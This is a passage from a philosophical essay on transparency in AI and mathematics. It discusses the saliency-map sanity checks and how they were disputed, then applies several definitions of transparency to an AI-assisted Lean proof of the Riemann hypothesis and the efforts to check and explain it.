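The simplest saliency map colours each pixel *x*<sub>i</sub> according to the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>, the rate at which the score *S* changes when the pixel changes slightly. Other methods adjust this calculation. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network from the score to the pixels.

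In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, redrawing the map after each step. For example, if a classifier takes two pixels as input and its score is 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, its gradient map has the values 3 and −1. If random weights of 0.2 and 5 replace the original ones, the map should change too. A map that stayed the same would not depend on the weights, which contain everything the classifier has learned.

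In the other test, the team trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess the labels of new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or shuffled ones, the map can't explain how scans are related to diagnoses.

Gradient maps and maps from the GradCAM method changed in both tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as having fully passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a variant that combines it with GradCAM, hardly changed no matter how many layers the team randomised.

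Some other methods gave mixed results. People could still make out a bird in the maps after the team randomised several blocks of layers, even though the ranking of the pixels from most negative to most positive no longer resembled the original. The team also tried an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

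Such a map for the lesion classifier might outline a mole's border. That would reassure a dermatologist about the classifier, because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, but an untrained network could have produced much the same map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed some of these conclusions in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the test images were too simple. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a good map should highlight it for a trained network and may well do so for an untrained one. Similar maps for the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores what a network has learned. Testing that requires images for which the maps should differ.

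Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should produce different maps. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both photographs for an untrained network. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

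Yona and Greenfeld defended only some uses of guided backpropagation. For ordinary images of digits, the method still produced nearly the same maps for trained and untrained networks, so someone who sees only one such map can't tell whether it reflects anything the network learned. They also accepted that nobody should explain a model with a method that doesn't depend on the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in images, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes them in a review of how to evaluate explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the test with random weights to check its new method.

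Not everyone in the community was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues cite researchers who had already shown mathematically that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the network. But they also describe some of the failing methods as widely deployed. If most of a community can make this mistake, there is no obvious reason why all of it couldn't.

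A practice-based definition can allow for such mistakes if it distinguishes a community's aims from its habits. Adebayo and colleagues were machine-learning researchers, and they judged the maps by an aim the field already had, finding faults in networks. On this account, researchers who trusted attractive maps were failing by their own standards.

Defenders of a universal definition can accept this history and point to the principle behind the tests, that an explanation of a network has to depend on the network. People can see this without studying machine learning, just as they can see without studying astrology that a horoscope with the same text for everyone doesn't describe anyone in particular. Although insiders ran the tests, the principle would be true without them, and the maps wouldn't have become explanations if researchers had voted to reject it.

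This argument seems correct, but it establishes only a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. How accurate or detailed it has to be depends on what people want to do with it, so Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods one task at a time. A community can therefore be wrong about whether its models are transparent, but a general principle is enough to find only the crudest mistakes, and finding subtler ones requires knowing what the explanations are for.

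### One concept or only a shared word

"Transparent" may cover both being able to check how a result came about and being able to understand it, two conditions that used to go together. Anyone who can check the clinic's five-question scoring sheet, for example, can also understand it. "Heavy" similarly covers both mass and weight. People who stay on Earth can use one word for both because things with more mass also weigh more, but astronauts need two concepts.

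De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, make a similar argument about the word "proof". They distinguish a logical sense, in which a proof is something a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible sense, in which a proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. Proofs used to meet both definitions because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce proofs that meet only the first.

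The reverse has happened too. In the 1990s, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had presented an important theorem with a great insight but incomplete proofs, which made it harder for others to work in the area.

De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof has to be both logical and intelligible. Transparency could likewise be one concept with two requirements. Others would say that it is two concepts, which should have separate names. So far, this could be just a disagreement about how to count concepts.

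The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether people still disagree. Without "transparent", Zednik and Durán have little left to argue about in the ink case. Koskinen and Peters, however, would still disagree about what scientists have to know before they can answer for a model's results. They can disagree about this only because they have the same thing in mind.

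This makes a common core more plausible but doesn't identify it. One candidate is the ability to say how a result would change if something were different. A good test would be a case in which people can check every step but still lack this ability.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

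and its extension to complex numbers for which this sum doesn't settle on a value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

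Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or from what the kernel has already accepted. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists what else people should check when an AI has written the code: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

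Only someone who understands the mathematics can answer the question about meaning. The post illustrates this with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed on all four points within a day. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) behind them.

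People used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Breitner's own checker also accepted the proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition also passed Rubinstein's checks.

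Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with help from AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which the guide proves outright. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and locates the difficulty in a single estimate.

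### The definitions applied to the proof

The example here is a number theorist in early December 2026 who has the code and both guides. The process to assess is the derivation of the theorem from the axioms, not the process by which Claude found it. Most of the definitions weren't written for proofs, so some of these verdicts require extending them beyond their intended use.

| Account | Is the proof transparent to the number theorist? | Reason |
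|---|---|---|
| Humphreys (2004) | Yes, if computers may do the checking | Lean breaks the derivation into acceptable steps and checks that they fit together |
| Humphreys (2009) | No | The number theorist doesn't know all the relevant steps |
| Beisbart | No | It is hard to understand why the theorem holds, or what would follow from different assumptions |
| Creel | The checking is; the proof's strategy mostly isn't | The checkers' rules, code and runs are open to inspection, but the strategy is known only in outline |
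| Barbiero and colleagues (2025) | Yes, trivially | Anyone who knows the theorem can predict its answer for every zero |
| User-relative schema | For using the theorem, yes; for adapting the method, no | The two purposes require different information |
| Practice-based account | Not yet | Mathematicians accept the proof but still have to explain its ideas |

Humphreys's two formulations lead to opposite answers here. Under the 2004 formulation, the answer depends on whether people can divide the process into acceptable steps, and with a computer's help they can. Under the 2009 formulation, it depends on what somebody knows. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading 17 million lines would take about 16 years without a day off, whereas 76,000 lines would take less than a month.

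If the relevant elements are the lines, the shorter version made the proof much less daunting within five days. But one line of Lean can stand for a great many elementary steps. If those steps are the relevant elements, even the shorter version may be far too long for anyone to know in full.

Beisbart's definition requires more than checking a proof. Lean can help answer some what-if questions. If a mathematician deletes an intermediate result, for example, Lean will identify where the proof breaks. This shows that the proof needs that result, but not whether every proof of the theorem would, or whether the same method could prove something else. A mathematician who understood the proof could probably say something about both.

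How Creel's three forms of transparency apply to a computer-assisted proof depends on whether one looks at the program that checks the cases or at the proof itself. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey discuss the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check 1,834 cases. Nobody could check them all by hand, but the program did just what a mathematician would have done, so Duede and Davey call its computations transparent.

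They argue that the same goes for a program that checks proofs. If people understand how the program works, they can gain mathematical knowledge from its result, even if an opaque AI wrote the proof and nobody can read all of it. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed such a check, we would have good reason to believe the hypothesis, but only the checking would be transparent, not the ideas in the proof.

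Barbiero and colleagues' definition gives the strangest result. Suppose a function receives one of the zeros in question and returns "yes" if the zero's real part is ½. The theorem guarantees that the answer is always "yes", so a student who has read only the headline can predict every output without knowing why. Barbiero and colleagues designed their definition for machine-learning models and have since decided that prediction isn't enough, and the proof is an extreme example of the reason.

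The schema handles the case more sensibly. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always works if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge proved the form it needs. A programmer who wants to rely on the test needs to know what the theorem says and that people have checked the proof properly. A number theorist who wants to use the proof's method on another problem needs to know how that method works. Calling the proof transparent to the programmer is still a little odd, because the programmer, like the doctor prescribing aspirin in 1950, relies on something without knowing how it works.

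### Correct but not yet understood

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but many mathematicians want a proof to give them understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), published two months before Alpöge's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They wrote that after someone solves a famous problem, mathematicians usually give talks about the solution, discuss it and simplify it, until ideally a textbook can present it to students.

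This description could serve as a practice-based standard for the transparency of proofs. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still far from transparent. On the day the proof was released, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluids with a human-readable proof, and the least digested was the Riemann hypothesis.

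Not every mathematician puts understanding first. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. But someone can care most about reliability without thinking that a successful check amounts to understanding. The Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the proof but still looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. These mathematicians seem to disagree more about how much understanding matters than about what it is, which is some evidence that they share a concept.

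Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding changes over time. For example, mathematicians have accepted the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it.

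Under a practice-based definition, an opaque proof could become transparent without anybody learning anything new about it, if mathematicians decided that they understand a proof whenever a team can interpret it piece by piece. A defender of practice could reply that standards have changed before, as with the proof classifying the finite simple groups, and mathematics was no worse for it. But people wrote each part of that proof and presumably understood what they wrote, so lowering the standard for a proof that nobody wrote by hand would be a bigger change.

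Explanations of the proof also need checking, for the same reason that saliency maps do. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two didn't correspond. The successful Lean check therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the written argument was right. Similarly, someone could memorize a clear guide to the Riemann proof and still be wrong about how the Lean code proves the theorem.

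Sernau and colleagues call one edition of the shorter proof readable, even though it is about four times as long as the compact edition. Their choice suggests that transparency depends on more than how many lines a person has to get through.
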